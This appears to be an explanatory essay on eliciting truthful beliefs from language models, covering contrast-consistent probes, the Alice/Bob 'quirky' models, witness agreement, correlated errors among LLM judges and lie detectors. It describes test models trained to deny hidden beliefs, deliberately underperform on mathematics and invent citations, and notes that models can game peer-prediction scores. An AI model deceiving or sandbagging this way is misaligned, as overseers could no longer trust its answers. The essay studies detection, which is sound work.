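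Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's credence in a sentence on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A theorem prover publishes new proofs every day. A *trader* is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day, and whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the day's number. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

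If the reasoner always priced a sentence and its negation at $0.60 each, a trader could repeat the Dutch book from the rain example every day. To prevent this, the sum of the two prices must approach $1. Suppose also that a fast program can list certain theorems long before the prover reaches them, but the reasoner keeps pricing them at $0.50. A trader could buy them, wait for the proofs and collect $1 for each. The reasoner must therefore learn to recognize such theorems before they are proved.

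The logical induction criterion is a Dutch book condition modified so that the bookmaker has limited computing power and may use published proofs. An ordinary Dutch book argument does not count losses to a bookmaker who bets on rain after seeing it, but a logical inductor must not be exploitable by bookmakers who read the latest proofs.

The main theorem of *Logical Induction* is that a computable logical inductor exists. The algorithm simulates the traders, gives each a limited budget, and sets each day's prices so that their combined trades gain almost nothing in any world. Its credences become coherent in the limit, approaching 1 for every sentence the prover eventually proves and 0 for every sentence it refutes. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor also outpaces the prover, because when theorems fit a pattern, it learns to give them high credence before the prover proves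 them.

When a logical inductor can find no pattern, it bases its credences on frequencies. For example, some digits of π are so far along that no fast program can calculate them in time. If these digits look random to every fast program, the inductor's credence that a given one is a 7 approaches 10%. These credences are calibrated, but they do not distinguish the true sentences from the false ones until the proofs appear.

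Two logical inductors that read the same proofs can still differ:

- On any particular day, their credences may be as far apart as we like, because changing an inductor's prices on finitely many days does not violate the criterion.
- Their credences in a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute may never meet. The criterion only keeps the limit away from 0 and 1.

The second kind of disagreement matters in practice if the prover publishes observations as well as proofs. A logical inductor learns from these observations, and Garrabrant and colleagues say it can learn any empirical pattern given enough computing time. But if neither proof nor observation ever settles whether the diamond is in the vault, the criterion does not determine the answer.

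### Counting labels

If the list of rivals is finite, we can calculate how many labels it takes to exclude them. Suppose a million features are unrelated to the truth and agree with any given label half the time, independently of one another. Each label excludes about half of those that remain. After 10 labels about 977 survive, after 20 about one does, and after 30 the chance that any are left is about one in a thousand. In a single afternoon, someone could check enough facts to exclude nearly all the coin-flip probes that have zero CCS loss on a small dataset.

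Rivals that often agree with the truth take more work. If a feature matches the truth on a share q of the questions, it survives n randomly chosen labels with probability q^n:

| Share of checkable questions on which the rival is right | Chance that it survives 20 labels | Labels needed to reduce a million such rivals to about one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 20 |
| 90% | 12% | 131 |
| 99% | 82% | 1,375 |
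| 100% | 100% | No number is enough |

The calculation assumes that the labels are correct. If one label in twenty were wrong, a feature that matched the truth perfectly would match all 20 labels in a strict test only 36% of the time, so researchers would have to allow some mismatches and use more labels.

The bottom row matters most. If experts supply the labels, expert opinion matches every label by definition, true or not. More labels from the same experts would not help, however many there were. One correct label on a question the experts got wrong would rule out this rival, but someone has to get it from another source, as Galle did with a telescope.

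A researcher could test a feature on questions that experts answered wrongly in 1990 and can answer correctly now. This would rule out a feature that represents the opinion of 1990, but not one that represents the opinion of today. Forecasts of future events are a better test, because the outcomes can surprise every living expert. But a feature could match the outcomes of elections and football matches and still follow human opinion on questions that are never settled.

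### How many features resemble truth?

In 2022 Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, argued that researchers might not need many labels, because a model should have only a few features that behave like truth.

1. A capable model will represent whether a statement is actually true, because this helps it predict text. Burns thought this about 75 to 80% likely, if researchers may adjust the model slightly.
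2. On a random question, the model may also represent what a person would say. It has little reason to represent what Bill Gates in particular would say, unless the prompt mentions him.
3. A method like CCS could list all the consistently represented candidates. It would find one, then search for another with a low loss that is uncorrelated with the first, and continue.
4. Choosing among the candidates takes little information. Burns expected one to three bits, which is enough for two to eight candidates, but thought that even ten bits, for 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

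He also proposed a way to supply the last bits without labels. People know less than a very capable model, so on hard questions the feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should be closer to 0% or 100%.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that language models can represent many features, probably including the beliefs of the people whose writing they predict. They also mention that Fabien Roger constructed several different probes in 2023 that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy. His result shows that there can be more than one candidate, but not that each represents somebody's beliefs.

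Burns's partial answer is to count only features that a model represents consistently. A feature for what astrologers believe about Mars, for example, may be active when the model processes a horoscope but not when it processes a question about contract law. Nobody has counted the features that are active on every kind of question, so this part of the dispute remains open.

The number of candidates may matter less than either side suggests. By the calculation above, going from 1,000 unrelated candidates to a million requires only ten more labels. Identifying truth depends on whether any available evidence separates the last two candidates, truth and informed human opinion. Burns's test for this works when people know that they don't know the answer. In the vault example, people are confident that the diamond is there, so the feature for human opinion would indicate just as much confidence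 as the feature for the model's belief, and the test could not tell them apart.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether probes can track the truth when a model's answers do not. The experiment trained models to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes if "Bob" did. On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. On reviews, it looks for words from a list of positive words and ignores what the reviewer meant. Using 12 datasets and 8 base models produced 96 models to study, all small by current standards.

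The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. The labels from Alice's prompts fit two rules equally well, "what is true" and "what the model is about to answer", and only Bob's prompts separate these rules. The hardest test trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones.

Mallen and colleagues measured how often a probe scores a true example above a false one. On Bob's hard questions, a probe that had learned Bob's answers managed this 53% of the time. A probe that had learned Alice's answers managed 87% on her own hard questions. The table gives the share of this gap that each method recovered:

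| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs (with labels) | 75% | Not tested |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Principal component analysis | 54% | 36% |

When training was not limited to easy questions or testing to hard ones, the best method recovered 89%. So while the models gave Bob's wrong answers, they still represented the correct ones, and labels from situations where the models were truthful were enough to find them.

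The results for CCS are less encouraging. Its main attraction is that it can learn from questions nobody can label, but Mallen and colleagues found that adding those questions to its training data made it much worse. They conclude that the unsupervised methods gain nothing here from not needing labels. This fits the salience explanation, since Bob's prompts add his answers as a rival feature. However, CCS probes that did well on Alice's prompts nearly always did well on Bob's, which was less consistently true of probes trained with labels.

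The choice of layer accounted for some of the probes' success. A model processes text in a series of layers, and probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one on the training questions. Applying this rule requires no labels from Bob's prompts, but it is trusted because middle layers had done better in tests with known answers.

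The performance of CCS also depended on the format of the prompts. When the researchers varied the format for the model Mistral 7B, the share of the gap that CCS recovered from Alice's easy questions fell from 67% to about zero. The share recovered by logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

They also trained a detector to flag unusual patterns in the probes' outputs, using only Alice's easy questions as examples of normal behaviour. With the best probes, it ranked Bob's hard questions as more unusual than Alice's hard ones about 95% of the time. Such a detector may warn people not to trust an answer, but it doesn't provide the correct one.

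These experiments give real evidence that a probe can separate truth from a model's output, but less evidence that it can separate truth from expert opinion. The models had learned the relevant facts before the researchers taught them Bob's mistakes, and the mistakes followed simple rules. On every question, the correct answer was also the one a well-informed person would give.

### From easy questions to hard ones

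*Easy-to-hard generalisation* means training a model on easy questions and hoping that what it learns carries over to hard ones. Research on it has produced conflicting results. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker generalisation. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of thousands of language models, using a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and the chance of a correct answer is

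1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher. Kordi and colleagues found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded answers, then divided each benchmark into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

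Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and for large gaps some models did worse than before any training. The pattern was broadly the same for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, although it varied between benchmarks.

These results count against the general claim that labels for easy questions are enough, but they don't directly address the problem of a researcher who has no labels for hard questions. Kordi and colleagues found that the questions that are hard for models are often not the ones people find hard. Measures such as school grade and answer length had little or no consistent relation to their difficulty scores. They think this explains why earlier studies, which mostly relied on human ratings, were more optimistic. But researchers lack labels where people can no longer check the answers, so a split based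 on human difficulty is closer to the practical problem. The experiments also trained models to give better answers, which is a different task from finding an answer that a model already represents.

For probes, the evidence is mixed. In one test, Canavan and colleagues looked for malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data in which at least 99% of the sequences were safe. On Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained only to compare the sizes of numbers ranked malicious and safe sequences correctly 87% of the time, and no other method without labels for the task exceeded 75%. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of probe did so 67% of the time. A direction that separates true from false statements about numbers can therefore be useful on a very different subject, but its accuracy there depends on the model.

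*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers the same hope for AI systems that do research people find hard to judge. Some developers expect training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to carry over to such research. The paper gives the example of a system trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests do not reliably measure honesty, the system could predict their results perfectly without learning to judge honesty. The paper argues that people need a better way to evaluate performance on the hard task itself to find out whether training on a substitute has worked, perhaps by dividing the hard task into parts they can check.

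## Independent sources and causal tests

People who cannot check an answer often ask someone else, and agreement between separate sources can be strong evidence even without labels. A researcher can also change a language model's internal state and observe what happens to its output. Both methods rely on causal facts that coherence does not determine, such as where the sources got their answers and what the model does with its internal state.

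### Witnesses who agree

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". There are so many false stories they could tell that they would hardly ever tell the same one by chance.

Suppose one of 100 suspects robbed a bank, and our initial credence that each did it is 1%. Each witness names the real robber 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 suspects at random. A witness then names John with probability 0.1 if he is the robber and 0.9/99, or about 0.009, if he isn't. By Bayes's rule, each independent report naming John multiplies the odds that he did it by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 11. The odds start at 1 to 99, so one report raises them to 11 to 99 (10%) and a second to 121 to 99 (55%).

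| Witnesses who name John | Independent, each right 10% of the time | The same, but the others copy the first | Independent, each naming a suspect at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 55% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 93% | 10% | 1% |

A witness who copies the first witness will name John whether he is guilty or innocent, so her report multiplies the odds of his guilt by 1. The same is true of a witness who picks a name at random.

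Agreement among one person's beliefs may be like agreement among witnesses who copied their statements. A novelist can write three statements that name John as the bank robber, with the same content that three real witnesses might have given. Their agreement is no evidence against him, because she could have written them whoever robbed the bank.

BonJour, the defender of coherence who proposed the observation requirement, claimed in 1985 that independent agreement would be evidence even if no witness had any credibility of her own. Michael Huemer (1997) and Erik Olsson (2002) showed that this is false under the usual definition of independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sketches the proof for two reports, E1 and E2, that a proposition A is true:

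1. If each report is worthless by itself, P(A given E1) = P(A). By Bayes's rule, E1 is then equally probable whether A is true or false, and so is E2.
2. The reports are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the truth value of A is fixed, one report does not change the probability of the other. The probability of both reports is therefore the product of their separate probabilities, both when A is true and when it is false.
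3. These two products are equal, so the pair of reports is also equally probable either way, and P(A given E1 and E2) = P(A).

Lewis had accepted this limit. On his view, agreement can amplify credibility that the witnesses already have, but cannot create it.

### Mutual support and probability

Philosophers in this debate use "coherence" to mean that propositions support one another, which is a stronger condition than obeying the probability axioms. "Mutual support" is a less confusing name for it. One measure of mutual support divides the probability that A and B are both true by the probability that at least one is. Another divides that same probability of both being true by the product of their separate probabilities.

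Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of mutual support guarantees that, other things being equal, a story with more mutual support is more likely to be true. This holds even if the witnesses are independent and have some credibility. They found two sets of three propositions as an example. Which set is more probable depends on how reliable the witnesses are.

The same thing happens when three witnesses each make a different claim and we ask whether all three are true. Let x be the chance that a witness makes her claim if it is false, divided by the chance that she makes it if it is true. Good witnesses have x = 0.1 and poor ones have x = 0.5. Each false claim multiplies the probability of hearing all three reports by x.

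| | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Initial credence that all three claims are true | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exactly one is false | 0 | 0.2 |
| Exactly two are false | 0.9 | 0 |
| All three are false | 0 | 0.7 |
| Credence in the whole story after hearing good witnesses | 92% | 83% |
| Credence in the whole story after hearing poor witnesses | 31% | 35% |

With good witnesses, the main danger is a single mistake, which is possible only in the second story. With poor witnesses, two or three mistakes are also fairly likely. A measure that depends only on the initial probabilities ranks the two stories the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

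In *The Impossibility of Coherence* (2005), Olsson gives a different proof. He considers two witnesses who make the same claim, and varies the claim's initial probability and the probability that the witnesses are reliable. Any measure whose value depends on the claim's initial probability then ranks some pair of cases wrongly. Olsson notes that neither his theorem nor the one by Bovens and Hartmann implies the other.

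These theorems show that more mutual support does not guarantee a higher probability of truth, but it could still be a useful rough guide. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, most cases with more mutual support had a higher probability of truth, for almost every seriously proposed measure of support.

Huemer's *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 article of the same name, argues that probability theory alone doesn't refute the coherence theory of justification. He objects that the theorems hold too few other things equal. In the example, the claims' initial credences average 40% in the first story but only 23% in the second. If we also require the claims to start with equal credences, no such reversal is possible with three claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding more conditions of this kind could eventually make the link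 between mutual support and truth trivial.

Huemer also points out that one witness who repeats herself produces the same content as two who agree independently. If only the second case counts as coherence, then coherence depends on the sources as well as the content. This seems right, but it means that an observer who sees only the content cannot tell whether there is any coherence.

His reply to his own 1997 proof is less convincing. He now requires only that one witness's report has no effect on our credence in A if the other witness fails to support it. Suppose A starts at 0.5, and the witnesses behave as follows:

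| | Both assert A | Exactly one does | Neither does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A is true | 40% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| If A is false | 20% | 20% | 60% | 100% |

An unsupported report leaves the credence at 0.5, while two agreeing reports raise it to 0.67. But if we hear the first witness assert A before we know what the second will do, our credence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63. The first report must raise our credence whenever Huemer's condition holds and agreement raises the credence, because the second witness will either confirm the report, which raises the credence above its starting value, or fail to, which leaves it at that value. The first witness therefore has some credibility of her own, as Lewis required. Huemer still finds the coherence theory implausible.

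### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The bank example assumes that we know how reliable the witnesses are. We can sometimes calculate this from how often they agree. In 1979 Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several observers without knowing the correct answers.

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple formula for three sources. Suppose the sources answer many yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is "yes" for half of them. Suppose also that the sources' errors are independent of each other, and that each source is equally accurate whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no".

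1. Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. Let Y be the correct answer and s1 the first source's answer. The product s1 × Y is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is a1 = 2 × accuracy − 1.
2. The product s1 × s2 is +1 when the first two sources agree and −1 when they disagree. Its average, E12, is the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. We can observe this without labels.
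3. Because Y × Y = 1, the product s1 × s2 equals (s1 × Y) × (s2 × Y). The errors are independent, so the average of this product is the product of the averages, and E12 = a1 × a2. In the same way, E13 = a1 × a3 and E23 = a2 × a3.
4. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a1² = E12 × E13 / E23.

If the three pairs agree on 74%, 70% and 65% of the questions, then E12 = 0.48, E13 = 0.40 and E23 = 0.30. This gives a1² = 0.64, so a1 is 0.8 and the first source is 90% accurate. The other two are 80% and 75% accurate.

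Researchers use such estimates to produce training data cheaply. For example, an analyst might look for interviews with Bernie Sanders in television recordings by combining a program that recognises his face with one that searches the captions for his name. The method estimates each program's reliability and weights their outputs accordingly.

The formula becomes unstable if the second and third sources agree only slightly more often than they would by chance, because E23 is then close to zero. *Comprehensively identifying Long Covid articles with human-in-the-loop machine learning* (2022) therefore discards any pair of sources whose agreement could be due to chance and averages the estimates from the remaining groups of three.

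The formula can also overestimate accuracy when sources tend to answer "yes". Suppose three sources each say "yes" to a random 90% of the questions. They agree 82% of the time, so each E is 0.64 and the formula puts their accuracy at 90%, although their answers are unrelated to the truth. The formula assumes that a source is equally accurate on both kinds of question, but these sources are right on 90% of the questions whose answer is "yes" and only 10% of the rest. With a balanced set of questions, we can correct for this by subtracting the product of the two sources' average answers, 0.8 × 0.8, which leaves zero. More generally, *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) proves that researchers can estimate separate accuracies for the two kinds of question if they know how common each kind is.

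### What the sources have in common

Even if all its assumptions hold, the formula gives only a1², which leaves the sign of a1 unknown. Sources with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 75% agree as often as sources with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25%, because reversing every answer leaves every agreement unchanged. Fu and colleagues choose between the two solutions by assuming that the sources are better than random on average. This assumption is often reasonable, but it has to come from outside the agreement data.

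A second, more serious ambiguity arises because the calculation never uses the fact that Y is the truth. It works for anything that all three sources follow with independent errors. Suppose popular belief is right on 60% of the questions, and the sources repeat it 90%, 80% and 75% of the time, with errors unrelated to the truth. The sources agree with each other as often as before, so the formula again gives the first one an accuracy of 90%. Its real accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%.

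With a fourth source, we can check whether a single common cause explains the agreement. If it does, E12 × E34 should equal E13 × E24, since both are the product of all four values of a. The two products would also be equal if the common cause were popular belief rather than truth.

Human labels with errors cause a related problem. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that scoring an automated judge against such labels measures its agreement with the annotator. If the annotator is 90% accurate and agrees with the judge 74% of the time, the judge's value of a is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, for an accuracy of 80%. This correction again assumes independent errors, and it requires knowing the annotator's accuracy beforehand.

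### Language models as witnesses

Developers often ask several language models to judge which of two answers is better, and treat a majority as strong evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used questions with trusted answers to measure how far such judges make the same mistakes. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five models with two styles of prompt. They summarise the dependence as an effective number of judges,

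n/(1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With r = 0.206, ten judges carry about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones.

Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each 91–93% accurate on one set of questions, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies did not seem to help, because their models shared errors about as much as three Gemini models from Google did. Adding weaker models to a panel of six strong ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, since weak and strong models tend to make different mistakes. But the majority of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models.

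*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar pattern in a panel of nine models. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. About half of the mistakes on these items were reports of a contradiction where there was none.

Shared errors of this size would badly distort an accuracy estimate based on agreement. On questions about safety, the three strong models in Hossain and colleagues' study averaged 71% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.60. If each model had exactly that accuracy and each pair had that correlation, each E would be 0.42² + 0.60 × (1 − 0.42²), or about 0.67. The formula would then estimate their accuracy at 91%, and only a check against the trusted answers would expose the overestimate.

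*Peer prediction* uses agreement to reward honest answers, not to estimate accuracy. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for settings such as product ratings, where nobody can check a report. Developers could apply the same rule to language models, scoring each model's answer by how well it predicts another model's.

The first two sources in the earlier example have accuracies of 90% and 80%. If the first privately concludes "yes", the second will say "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The examiner turns the first source's report of "yes" into a 74% forecast that the second will say "yes", and a report of "no" into a 26% forecast, then applies the Brier score, where lower is better. An honest report has an expected score of 0.19 and a dishonest one 0.42, so honesty is better as long as the second source is also honest.

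The sources can also score well without being honest. If both reverse all their answers, their expected score is still 0.19. If both say "yes" to everything, they score 0.07, which is better than they would do by answering honestly. An examiner can remove the advantage of always saying "yes" by subtracting the agreement between answers to unrelated questions, but this doesn't rule out reversal. A language model that knows a popular belief is false, but expects its peer to repeat it, also gets a better score by repeating it.

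### Four criteria for a belief

We usually have only the words of human witnesses, but with a language model, researchers can also examine and change the activations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether a feature in the activations is a belief. A feature can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: the probe is mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know.
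- *Coherence*: the values roughly obey the probability axioms, extend to compound sentences, and stay the same when a sentence is reworded.
- *Uniformity*: the same probe works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the feature to determine what to write.

The first criterion, accuracy, requires labels, so researchers can test it only on settled questions. It is weak by itself because, on those questions, "true" coincides with properties such as "true and easy to verify online". In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on accuracy alone. Herrmann and Levinstein found that these probes were over 80% accurate on common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even after some training on other negated sentences.

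Uniformity would help researchers apply a probe to questions without labels. But in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between positively and negatively phrased sentences, which is some evidence against uniformity. A model might therefore track truth in several separate ways. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this possibility and treat uniformity as a requirement for a representation that people can find and interpret.

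### Changing a representation

To test for use, researchers change a feature and observe the result, as Marks and Tegmark did in an experiment that Herrmann and Levinstein describe:

1. Find a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones.
2. Ask the model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true, and record the probabilities it gives to the words "True" and "False".
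3. Ask again, but move the activations along the direction partway through the computation. If true statements usually have a reading of 2 and false ones −2, subtracting 4 makes this statement look false to the later layers.
4. Compare the new probabilities with the old ones. If "True" reliably becomes less probable, the model was probably using something along that direction.

Moving the activations the same distance in a random direction is a useful control, because any large disturbance might spoil the answer.

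The result is still ambiguous, because the direction might only represent the word the model is about to write. A better test uses tasks in which the belief affects the answer indirectly. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to buy a $50 or a $75 record player to save money. If researchers push its representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood, it might recommend the $75 player "because it is cheaper".

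Causal tests rule out features that the model does not use. If the final word "Banana" has no effect on how a model rates a film, changing the feature for that word should not change the rating. The tests do not rule out features for other people's opinions, because a model uses these too. If the model has to predict what Alice will say, changing the feature for her opinion will change the answer.

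Researchers can partly separate the two by changing the feature in prompts that do not mention Alice. Separating truth from informed human opinion is harder, because a model trained on human writing could use such opinion in almost every task. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody yet understands the overall procedure a model uses to turn beliefs into text. A model whose goal is to inform people and one whose goal is to deceive them would both use accurate beliefs but write different things.

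An intervention of this kind tests the link between a representation and the output. Truth-tracking also requires a link between the fact and the representation. To test this second link in the vault example, someone would have to remove the diamond while the camera still shows it in place, and see whether the representation changes. That person would know the diamond is gone, so the test relies on a label.

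### Test models with verified beliefs

A lie detector for language models should identify statements that a model makes while believing the opposite. To evaluate one, researchers need examples of real lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may only have learned to produce the words. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of publicly available test models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

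Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models, based on two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. Some secretly assume that the user is female, and some that the user is male, and they deny it when asked. Others deliberately do badly on mathematics in English, or invent academic citations. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

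The models might only have learned to write such reasoning, so Cooney and colleagues also gave them tasks outside the training data. For example, a user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", in which the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The older version of Qwen applied the gender it was trained to assume in 60% of such cases, and the newer version did so in 78%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the beliefs affect behaviour.

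Cooney and colleagues then tested two probes and a classifier that uses the model's answers to unrelated questions. They trained the "Apollo" probe on honest and deceptive statements of fact, and the "Did-You-Lie" probe on the model's reply when asked whether it has just lied. The table compares lies induced by a prompt with lies induced by training. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers labeled honest, so guessing scores 50%.

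| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | How often a trained lie scores above an honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% | 75% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 81% | 65% | 75% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 62% |

The last column shows that the probes still carried some information about trained lies, so part of the problem was where to set the threshold. The detectors also seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted a model to hide the user's gender instead of training it to, the Did-You-Lie probe reached 85%, but the other two detectors still did poorly. Training may therefore have weakened the Did-You-Lie probe, whereas the others generalise badly to this kind of lie.

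A separate language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 82%. The comparison favours this method because Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They acknowledge a circularity, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build verified tests only from lies that some method can detect. They also did not train any model to evade the detectors. They conclude that current detectors may help with an investigation but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

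Even a perfect detector would reveal only the model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein note that developers control a model's training data and prompts, and could in principle give it terrible beliefs. For example, one of the models that secretly assume a gender believes that its user is female and relies on this when it translates into French, but it would believe the same if the user were a man.
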